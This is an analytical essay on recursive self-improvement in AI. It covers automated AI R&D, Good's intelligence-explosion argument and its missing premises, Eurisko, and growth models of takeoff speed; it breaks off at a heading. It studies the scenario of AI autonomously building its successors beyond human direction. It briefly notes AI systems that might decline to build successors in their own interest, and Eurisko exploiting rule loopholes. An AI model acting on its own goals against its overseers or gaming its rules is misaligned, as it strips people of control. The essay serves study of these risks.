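# Recursive self-improvement by automating the design of AI development, and what it means for takeoff

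## What it means to automate the design of AI development

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now delegate part of the work to AI agents, which write software, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. An agent is a program in which a language model acts over many steps by running code and reading the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 calls this growing delegation AI R&D automation. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a stronger idea, a process in which improvements to an AI system make it better at producing further improvements. The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote about something like it in 1964. Whether anyone is doing it now depends heavily on how RSI is defined, and on some details of how laboratories make their models.

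### From an idea to a trained model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with a vast quantity of adjustable numbers. During training, the network predicts a piece of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. This process repeats across an enormous body of data. Later stages train the model on tasks and reward success.

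A large training run comes at the end of a longer process. Researchers choose an idea, such as a different way of ordering the data. Engineers write the code, and the team tests the idea on small models, where a failure wastes little computing power. Ideas that work go into the recipe for a large run, the team evaluates the resulting model, and someone decides what to try next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides this work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power, while research engineers implement the experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. The report also ranks the work by how hard it appears to automate, starting with engineering as the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership.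 It acknowledges that these levels overlap, since designing a new software system can take more sophistication than running a simple experiment.

All of this takes data, computing power ("compute") and people's time. Training compute is used for the final training runs, experimental compute for the trials leading up to them, and inference compute for running trained models. An AI research agent needs inference compute to come up with an idea and experimental compute to test it. Even superhumanly fast digital researchers would therefore have to wait for their experiments to finish, as the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* points out (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

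Better methods can substitute for compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grew roughly threefold a year over the past decade. Over the same period, compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the three gives a little over elevenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten, warning that every factor is uncertain. RSI is more than a thought experiment because the threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency came from people having ideas and testing them, which AI might do too.

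### Writing the code, running the search, redesigning the search

One small job in this pipeline is speeding up a laboratory's training program for a small model without changing what the program computes.

An engineer can give an AI model the slow part of a training program and ask for a faster version. The engineer then times the result, checks that training still works, and keeps or discards the change. In this case, AI writes the code and a person runs the development process.

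AI can also run that process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives its model Claude some training code and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up. Comparing the models with each other and with a person on the same task is more informative. However, people set the goal and the checks in advance, and producing a faster program does not make Claude better at the next test.

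The remaining possibility is that AI redesigns the search itself. The search might propose each new version by editing the fastest one so far, or it might start from several different versions and keep a record of what failed. It might time every candidate in full, or give each a short trial and reserve full runs for the promising ones. It might keep only the winner, or also keep a slower version that works on a different principle and could lead to a faster one. An AI system that changes these things is working on how candidates are proposed, tested and selected, and the faster training program is only evidence that the new search works. Of the possibilities, only this one automates the design of the development process. A faster program saves compute whenever the laboratory runs it, while a better search helps with every program the laboratory tries to speed up afterwards.

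AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI and presented in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is a fairly pure case of automating the design of AI development. An inner agent edits code for a range of AI research tasks. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's own code, including its rules for choosing which candidate to edit next, which to return and what to remember. A rewrite survives only if the inner agent then scores higher on held-out data with the same budget, so the improvement cannot come from extra spending. The system could not change the rule that the outer loop always kept the agent with the highest grade so far.

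Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, draw the line between running a search and redesigning it at the point where the space of possible designs stops being fixed. A program that changes how many times an agent retries a failed edit is still adjusting a setting that a person created. One that invents a new editing tool, or a new procedure for ranking competing patches, has changed how the agent works. That seems the right place to draw the line, though in practice many changes will fall close to it and be hard to classify.

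### When improvement is recursive

Redesigning a process is recursive only if the redesigned process is better at producing the next redesign. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) describes this requirement as a system that "gets better at getting better".

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, turn a version of this into notation. Let $h$ be the policy that does the task, here an agent that speeds up training code. Let $B$ be the choices that govern how the agent learns, such as a rule for picking which of its past rewrites to train on. Let $U$ be the procedure that revises those choices. In each cycle $t$,

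$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process, $E$ is new experience and $F$ is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The first line is ordinary learning. In the second, $U$ appears on both sides: the procedure for revising the learning rules puts out its own successor, and the next cycle uses that successor.

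A new $U$ might be worse than the old one. To show that it is better, Pu and colleagues want a controlled comparison in which the old and new procedures each produce further updates, with the same outside criteria and the same budget. Otherwise, a gain might come from extra compute or a change in what counts as success.

AIDE² shows how demanding this is. The same human-engineered agent did the rewriting throughout the main run, so the agents being revised improved while the reviser did not. Srikanth and colleagues then used one of the discovered agents as the reviser, and it kept producing improvements that passed the selection test. But because both loops were noisy and repeat runs were expensive, they could not decisively distinguish its performance from that of the human-engineered agent. AIDE² therefore automates part of the design of a research process, but it is still unclear whether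 the agents it produces are better at redesigning agents.

Some less exotic cases show what the test excludes.

A model that thinks about the training code for an hour instead of a minute may well find a better rewrite. The explainer *Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this iteration, because the output improves but the system does not. That can change if the laboratory trains its next model on the good answers from the long thinking, a feedback loop that Genewein and colleagues consider plausibly under way already. The process would then be recursive for as long as each model produced better training material than the last.

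A program that can improve itself will not necessarily keep improving. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions for a machine, and an optimising compiler also makes the result run faster. If an optimising compiler compiles its own source code, it produces a faster compiler. Yampolskiy imagines a 20% gain on the first pass, 3% on the second and, a few rounds later, none. The gains stop because the new compiler finishes sooner but applies the same optimisations as the old one, and soon there is nothing left for them to improve.

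A tuning program with fixed rules more clearly fails to qualify. It may try thousands of settings for the training code and find an excellent combination, but its way of searching never changes. Pu and colleagues put standard AutoML (automated selection of machine-learning methods and settings) in this class. They say much the same of standard meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, but does so by a prescribed rule. Yampolskiy also excludes buying more hardware, because a system that adds memory chips runs better without getting better at improving itself. He would count a system that engineers a faster type of memory.

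The hard case is the one that exists, a laboratory whose staff use coding agents, where the improver is the whole organisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement does not require a single program rewriting itself, and I think the logic is right.

People, agents, automated evaluators and machines can together form a recursive self-improvement loop, provided that what one cycle produces adds to the capacity for the next. A laboratory could meet that standard if its coding agents help build a better model, which then powers the next coding agents. Heavier use of AI does not show that a laboratory has met it. If agents write code faster than people can review it, the next model may arrive no sooner, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there. Yampolskiy classified human–AI teams as "indirect" recursive improvement, but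 hesitated to call the practice of 2015 self-improvement because the scientists themselves remained unenhanced. Whether a laboratory meets the standard depends on how much more it can discover per round because of its AI, which the share of code written by AI does not measure.

### Whether RSI has "already begun"

Much of the public argument over this question is an argument between definitions.

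The loosest definitions of RSI come close to counting any technology that aids its own improvement. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes RSI on his weblog as "when AI systems help train their successors". By that standard RSI has already begun, and arguably it began decades ago, when engineers first used computers to design computers. That is a reason to doubt that so loose a definition is much use for predicting the future. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the AI system must take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system for later work and later improvement. An agent that writes lessons into a memory file and consults the file when it next revises itself would seem to meet this definition, and many such agents already exist.

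At the other end, the AI Security Institute reserves the term RSI for full automation of AI development, with no human intervention. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, likewise describes RSI as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance, and Anthropic describes it as a system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. By this standard, RSI has not begun. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet", and the AI Security Institute notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

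Full automation is a poor guide to the speed of AI progress, because it concerns who does the work, not whether the gains build on each other. Progress in a fully automated laboratory could nearly stop if each advance were harder than the last. Progress could also speed up for years in a laboratory that falls short of full automation only because one person signs off on every machine-made redesign. Full automation is still a clear line, and it may be the right one for questions of human control.

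Yampolskiy distinguishes three ways software can change itself. Self-modification alters code without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection. Self-improvement makes a program perform better using much the same method, and runs into diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) can replace the method altogether, repeatedly, with each version better than the original at optimising later ones. He adds that a true RSI system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns. This definition assumes a lot, since people are still trying to find out whether returns diminish.

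Yampolskiy's labels have also changed in later work. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives the levels as self-modification, "weak RSI" and "strong RSI", but Yampolskiy called the middle level weak self-improvement and did not count it as recursive. The change matters because Zhang and colleagues place virtually all of today's self-improving language models and agents on that middle level, and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the top one. Nearly all of these systems therefore count as RSI under the newer labels, while none clearly does under Yampolskiy's.

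The test above, whether improvements raise the capacity to improve, is the definition that matters for how fast AI will advance. As of late 2026, AI systems meet it only partially. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but it finds no reliable acceleration. Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute. Toner and colleagues describe observers who look at the same use of AI inside companies and see either the early stages of a feedback loop or something like the move from paper to spreadsheets.

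RSI could drive an intelligence explosion or a takeoff, but it guarantees neither. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid, self-fuelling rise in AI capability; in some mathematical models of growth, capability goes to infinity in finite time. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and writers describe it by its speed, size and breadth. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-amplification starts when a gain in research ability yields enough extra progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. A loop can be recursive and still be well short of that point.

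## The argument from better designers to an intelligence explosion

The claim that a recursive loop would get past that point and run away rests on a short argument about machine design. I. J. Good published the classic version in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

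Good (1959) had already sketched the idea in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to work on designing a better one, and wrote that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, people would go from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones in very little time.

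### What Good left unstated

Part of the argument is true by definition, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual task must beat them at designing machines. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that such a machine can therefore design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. People designed this machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, which gives a series of ever more intelligent machines.

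But a series can rise for ever and still have a ceiling, as ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on never reach 1. If each machine improves on its designer by half as much as that designer improved on its own, every machine is better than the last and there is no explosion. Good also slid from what the machine could do to what would happen, and he gave no reason to think that the rounds of design would be quick. With the gaps filled, the argument has five premises:

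1. Designing AI is an intellectual task.
2. AI can come to do that task at least as well as people.
3. A better designer of AI can produce a still better designer.
4. Nothing outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips or a decision to stop, holds it back.
5. The gains do not shrink, and the rounds do not lengthen, so much that progress peters out.

If all five premises hold, AI capability rises very fast to far above the human level. Good stated that design is an intellectual task, and his definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it can do this task. He left out the premises about outside limits and the size and speed of the gains.

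### Whether AI can do the designing

AI development involves more than intellectual work, since laboratories also have to buy chips and wait for experiments. This is consistent with the premise that design is an intellectual task, but buying chips and waiting for experiments fall outside the self-improvement loop, so the argument needs another premise to cover them.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI to reach the human level at such work and then pass it. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to produce it too. The second is that most methods of building AI are what he calls extendible, meaning that people can easily improve them to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer, whereas human reproduction has no obvious equivalent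 that would produce more intelligent children. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside the old philosophical doubt about whether a machine can really understand anything. Behaviour is enough for this argument because a working design for a better AI has the same effects whether or not its designer understands it.

A more practical doubt is that AI may not be able to learn every part of the work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that recent gains in coding and mathematics owe much to training that rewards answers a program can check. A program can't check whether a research question is a good choice in the same way. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. The agents had to design, run and evaluate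 their own experiments, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did very badly at the rest, often continuing with approaches that had plainly failed.

Salvaggio expects advocates to reply that nobody attributes RSI to the models in that experiment. That reply is fair, because the premise is about what AI could eventually do, and agents from summer 2026 are weak evidence about later ones. But advocates still need to explain how training would reward good research judgement, which is much harder to grade than code.

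François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a broader objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and is not a quantity stored in a brain. A brilliant person who grew up without language or books would achieve little. He also argues that no individual could design an AI alone, because it takes a civilisation, with tools and knowledge accumulated over centuries. A machine as clever as one person would therefore be unable to design its own successor, and a cleverer one would soon be limited by its surroundings.

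Chalmers had anticipated part of this by restating the argument without general intelligence. He says it is enough that more of some specific ability, such as programming, helps produce still more of it, and that abilities people care about tend to rise with it. Whether they do is an open question, and an explosion in programming might leave scientific or political skill far behind. Chollet's objection is strong against a single isolated machine, but an AI agent in a laboratory starts with much of what civilisation has written down, along with the laboratory's software and machines. For a laboratory full of agents, the question is how much more a better designer can get out of the same surroundings.

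### Improving the improver

The premise that better designers produce better designers has its own history, including some in working software. In his 1959 paper, Good defined learning as modifying a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve. He called the method for making those modifications a procedure "of type II", and noted that an organisation could also learn at that level, "and so on". He did not connect these levels of learning to the explosion, which he introduced separately at the end.

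Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, described similar levels of improvement in human organisations in the 1960s. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2003) calls an organisation's main work A, the work of improving A is B, and the work of improving B is C. For a carmaker, A is assembling cars, B is redesigning the assembly line, and C might be finding a better way to test redesigns. Engelbart accepted that the returns on B eventually fall, but argued that investing in C makes B more productive, which in turn makes A more productive, giving "a kind of compound return on investment in innovation".

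Engelbart wanted computers to extend what groups of people can do, which he contrasted with automation. The three kinds of work in his scheme also form a sequence without a feedback loop, because a better car does not help anyone test assembly lines. An AI laboratory can close the loop because its product can do all three, but Engelbart's scheme gives no figure for how much the organisation gains from each cycle.

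Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build such a loop. His first discovery program, AM, made small changes to short pieces of code representing mathematical concepts, and used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide which results to pursue. It rediscovered much elementary mathematics. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

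In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of AM's successor, Lenat explains that AM stalled because it could not find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. So he made heuristics another subject for the program to explore. At first, the small edits that often turned one mathematical concept into another nearly always made a good heuristic useless. Lenat then designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that a small edit usually produced a meaningful variation. Eurisko's heuristics could then examine and rewrite other heuristics.

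Eurisko's one famous success began in 1981, when Lenat entered it in a tournament for a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets and used the differences between winners and losers to guide its next designs. Most rivals brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and a quite different Eurisko fleet won again in 1982. Lenat acknowledged that the program had mostly found loopholes in the rules. He also went through its output every morning, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and he credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

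Eurisko was less successful at improving itself. Lenat let it edit its own control code, but the edits always produced bugs. In mathematics, it found 11 valuable new heuristics in about 500 hours of running, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that little in elementary mathematics was still easy to discover because so many great minds had already worked on it.

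The effort of testing probably mattered too. Lenat found that testing a heuristic took about ten times the effort of testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to generate and test a dozen concepts to judge the heuristic. In the war game, a simulated battle lasting 2 to 30 minutes would show which fleet was better, but mathematics had no test as quick or as clear.

Eurisko shows that a program can improve the part of itself that makes improvements and still eventually stall, but it is weak evidence that every such program will. Lenat blamed the bugs partly on Eurisko's "inadequate mastery of programming", which is no longer an obvious weakness of AI.

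### Who or what is doing the improving

Eurisko was a single program editing itself, and for a long time most people pictured RSI this way. By 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist who popularised the term, was writing about a "seed AI", a system designed from the start to understand and rewrite itself. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length whether one such project could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

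The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with this argument. He held that capability comes from many small innovations, which many people and firms discover and then copy or trade, so a project that relied on improving itself would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky (2013) summarizes this position in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* but cautions that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, no single AI matters much compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, and AI progress depends for some time on what the whole economy contributes to research. As AI gradually takes over cognitive work, growth gradually speeds up.

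Yudkowsky replies that farming, science and computing all brought large gains, but people could never use those gains to give themselves faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could buy more hardware for itself and rewrite its own software, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

Hanson's objection bears more on who gets ahead than on whether progress accelerates. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* sets out the usual argument for a single winner, that a project whose AI improves itself gains a compounding advantage over its rivals. If innovations spread quickly, the rivals' progress compounds too. The gradual growth Hanson expects would still be fast by present standards. He has predicted that an economy with advanced AI would double every month to year, compared with roughly every two decades today.

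In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, the engineer Eric Drexler goes further and drops the idea of a self-improving agent, calling it a legacy view that predates modern AI. He describes recursive improvement as already happening through many specialised tools that people combine into increasingly automated workflows. For example, researchers once worked out by hand the formulas for adjusting a neural network's numbers during training. After software such as Theano automated this, far more people could build neural networks, and some of what they built now helps to write the next tools. Drexler expects that relieving any single bottleneck will have little effect, but that relieving all of them will be revolutionary.

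This is close to how laboratories work. But Drexler's examples show only that tools have made research easier, not that each round of tools makes the next come sooner. Automating those formulas helped enormously, though it could be done only once.

Salvaggio makes the same point by asking what the "self" in self-improvement is. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound builds into noise. Many AI agents are copies of one model with the same training, so their ideas tend to converge, but a loop needs variety and some outside signal of what counts as better. If the "self" is the model, the loop is far from closed, because human judgement, new data and experimental results all come from outside it. If the "self" is the laboratory, most of these come from inside, but the "self" then includes the people who work there.

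The microphone comparison goes too far when applied to a laboratory, because experiments produce information that was not in the model's training. The worry about variety is stronger, because a thousand copies of one researcher would contribute less than a thousand different researchers if the copies all have the same idea. Any estimate of what a large population of AI researchers could do has to account for this. Salvaggio does not say the problem is insoluble, and developers could respond by training agents differently.

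### What could hold the loop back from outside

Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war or a lack of resources. He concedes that most feedback loops in nature stop when something like energy runs out, but he expects enough energy for many generations of AI, which could also find new sources. His answer is less convincing for the computing power that research experiments need, because a laboratory can run short of it long before the world runs short of energy.

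The other defeaters are motivational, and Chalmers considers them the most likely. People might decide not to build such systems, or governments might prevent it. The systems might also decline to build successors, perhaps because people designed them that way or because they judged that a successor would not serve their interests. One could reply that a single advanced AI that wants to create a better one would be enough. Chalmers accepts this only if that AI comes first, since otherwise other advanced systems might be able to stop it.

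These points don't weaken the argument's logic, but they limit its conclusion to what would happen if people and machines let the process run. A slower outcome could result from their choices as well as from technical limits.

### How large the gains must be

Chalmers considers the premise about the size of the gains the most crucial. In its simplest form, his proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never reaches 22%. In his 2012 reply to the 26 contributions to a journal symposium on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on this thesis.

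He defends it by arguing that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing produced a computer and the average person would have produced nothing of importance. The example is weaker than it looks because it compares two designers facing the same problem. In a self-improving loop, the problem also gets harder, since each generation makes some of the easier discoveries and leaves the harder ones. A successor to Turing might be twice as able but find that the next advance is three times as hard.

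Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, put these two forces into one formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. An AI that works on itself adds more optimisation power as it gets better. Progress then speeds up only if recalcitrance grows more slowly than optimisation power. The formula makes the disagreement easy to state but does not settle it, because nobody can measure a system's recalcitrance in advance.

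Yudkowsky frames the same issue in terms of returns on reinvested thinking, and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. If $k$ is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, the reaction dies away when $k$ is below 1 and grows when $k$ is above 1. He then sketches what $k$ below 1, just above 1 and far above 1 would look like for AI.

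One argument that self-improvement would fizzle is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for linear gains in performance. If self-improvement is like this, an AI that puts $w$ units of work into improving itself would gain only about $\log(w)$. Using natural logarithms, a million units of work would gain it about 14 units. Adding those 14 to the original million would raise the next gain by only about 0.00001. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then accomplish only slightly more than one copy.

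Values just above 1 give the gradual acceleration that Yudkowsky associates with Hanson. To argue for values far above 1, he appeals to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not need exponentially more evolutionary effort. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also assumes that what was easy for natural selection is easy for engineers, but evolution, unlike AI engineers, was not working on a design that earlier researchers had already spent decades improving.

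In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that anything between a fizzle and an explosion was unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called a narrow "keyhole". But the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without anyone tuning it. He would answer, again, that people could not redesign their own minds during that time. This rules out the economy as a precedent for AI, but leaves the value of $k$ unknown.

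The reactor also shows that $k$ alone doesn't determine how fast growth is. With a $k$ of 1.0006, its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late, and without them the reaction would have died away. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same $k$, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Similarly, an AI that improves by rewriting software can use each improvement promptly to make the next, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait for it.

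Yudkowsky's earliest version of the argument, from 1996, relied on speed alone. If AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. The argument assumes that all the work of making computers faster speeds up along with the designers. Yudkowsky later abandoned it.

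Even a precise claim about returns depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose successive systems score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on one scale. On a base-2 logarithmic version of that scale they score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the runaway growth becomes linear. Chalmers accepts that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds has a rescaled version on which it fails, so he relies on scales that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks for a more specific argument, one that states a quantity and claims both that its growth accelerates and that the acceleration leads to a break in human history.

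Good's argument therefore doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself, or even a general notion of intelligence. To be valid, it needs a quantitative premise about returns, namely that each round of improvement quickly adds enough research ability to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next. That premise must be stated in real units, such as the research effort it takes to halve the compute for training a given model. Whether there would be an explosion then becomes a question to settle by measurement, and Good was too quick to call an explosion unquestionable.

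## When a feedback loop speeds itself up

A toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates Good's missing premise about returns. In the example, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and produces papers. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing that an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

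Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so the loop speeds up if the next doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it needs more. Suppose each researcher writes one paper a month. If a doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the next takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples while the workforce only doubles. Now suppose we start with one researcher and the work grows only by half each time, from two papers to three to four and a half. The doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and they keep getting shorter.

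### The Jones equation

A growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 puts this comparison into algebra. It explains how an economy can keep adding researchers for decades without growing any faster. Applied to AI, the equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $R$ is research effort and $dA/dt$ is the speed at which efficiency rises. The full version has a constant in front of the right-hand side, which only sets the units.

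The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them try the same things. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency:

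$$\frac{dA/dt}{A} = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

A laboratory's growth rate rises with its research effort and falls as progress accumulates, so it would keep falling if the laboratory never increased that effort. Real laboratories have increased their effort a great deal. Their staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

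For growth to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must rise by the same factor. When $R$ doubles, the top rises by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$. The bottom rises by the same factor if $A$ has gone up by $2^{\lambda/\beta}$, which is $\lambda/\beta$ doublings. This ratio is the returns to research:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

$r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. During steady growth, effort can be measured per year or as a running total, because the two double together. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, for example, $r$ is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

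### Letting AI do the research

Now suppose AI does all the research, again on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms halve the computing that each AI researcher needs, the laboratory can run twice as many. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, a step that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Replacing $R$ with $A$ in the growth rate gives

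$$\frac{dA/dt}{A} = \frac{A^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if $r$ is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. The growth rate stays constant if $r$ is exactly 1 and falls if $r$ is below 1.

If $\lambda-\beta$ is 0.2, the growth rate rises by a factor of $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, each time efficiency doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 13% less time than the one before, so a first doubling of 12 months is followed by one of 10.4 months. If $\lambda-\beta$ is −0.2 instead, the growth rate falls by the same factor and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The table gives the times in months for both cases, with a first doubling of 12 months.

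| $\lambda-\beta$ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 6th | First ten in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 6 | 70 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| −0.2 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 24 | 242 |

Ten doublings, which make AI research about a thousand times as efficient, take under six years in the accelerating case and about twenty in the fading one. The acceleration is gradual at first because efficiency has to rise 32-fold before the doubling time halves.

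As in Yudkowsky's abandoned 1996 argument, the accelerating series adds up to a finite time, because its terms shrink by a constant factor:

$$12 + 12(0.871) + 12(0.871)^2 + \dots = \frac{12}{1-0.871} \approx 93 \text{ months}$$

Taken literally, the equation implies that efficiency would become infinite after 93 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Physical limits aside, he notes that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, because someone or something has to design, train and start using each new generation of AI. If that always takes at least a month, at most 93 generations fit into 93 months. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Progress could still be faster than any exponential for a long time, but the equation must stop describing the world by month 93.

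The value of $r$ gives the direction of the change but not its pace. For example, $r$ is 1.25 when $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.8, and 1.67 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.3. Both pairs produce the same series of doublings because $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by 0.2 in each.

In this model, increasing $A$ reduces the compute needed to run each AI researcher, so more of them can run, but it doesn't make them more intelligent. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more accurate name for the result. He thinks the model may be a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Another weakness of the model is that algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute for training an AI, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute for running one. Forethought guesses that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months, but the two need not always improve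 at the same rate.

### Why full automation is not enough

In the Jones model, full automation makes research effort depend on efficiency, which creates a feedback loop. Automation alone does not make $\lambda$ greater than $\beta$, because easy ideas still run out and AI researchers can still duplicate each other's work.

Feedback is common in technology. Better chips power better tools for designing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. Yet the semiconductor industry has needed more and more research effort to keep its growth steady.

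A laboratory that could suddenly run the equivalent of millions of good researchers would move much faster, whether or not progress kept accelerating afterwards. Forethought guesses that the doubling time for software might drop from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month, and we ignore duplicated work, an $r$ of 0.7 makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress is slowing, AI software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. With an $r$ of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

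The two cases look alike for the first month or so, so a sharp speed-up just after automation would be little help in predicting whether progress would keep accelerating. Even a loop that was fading could still be fast enough to cause serious trouble.

### Whether r is above 1

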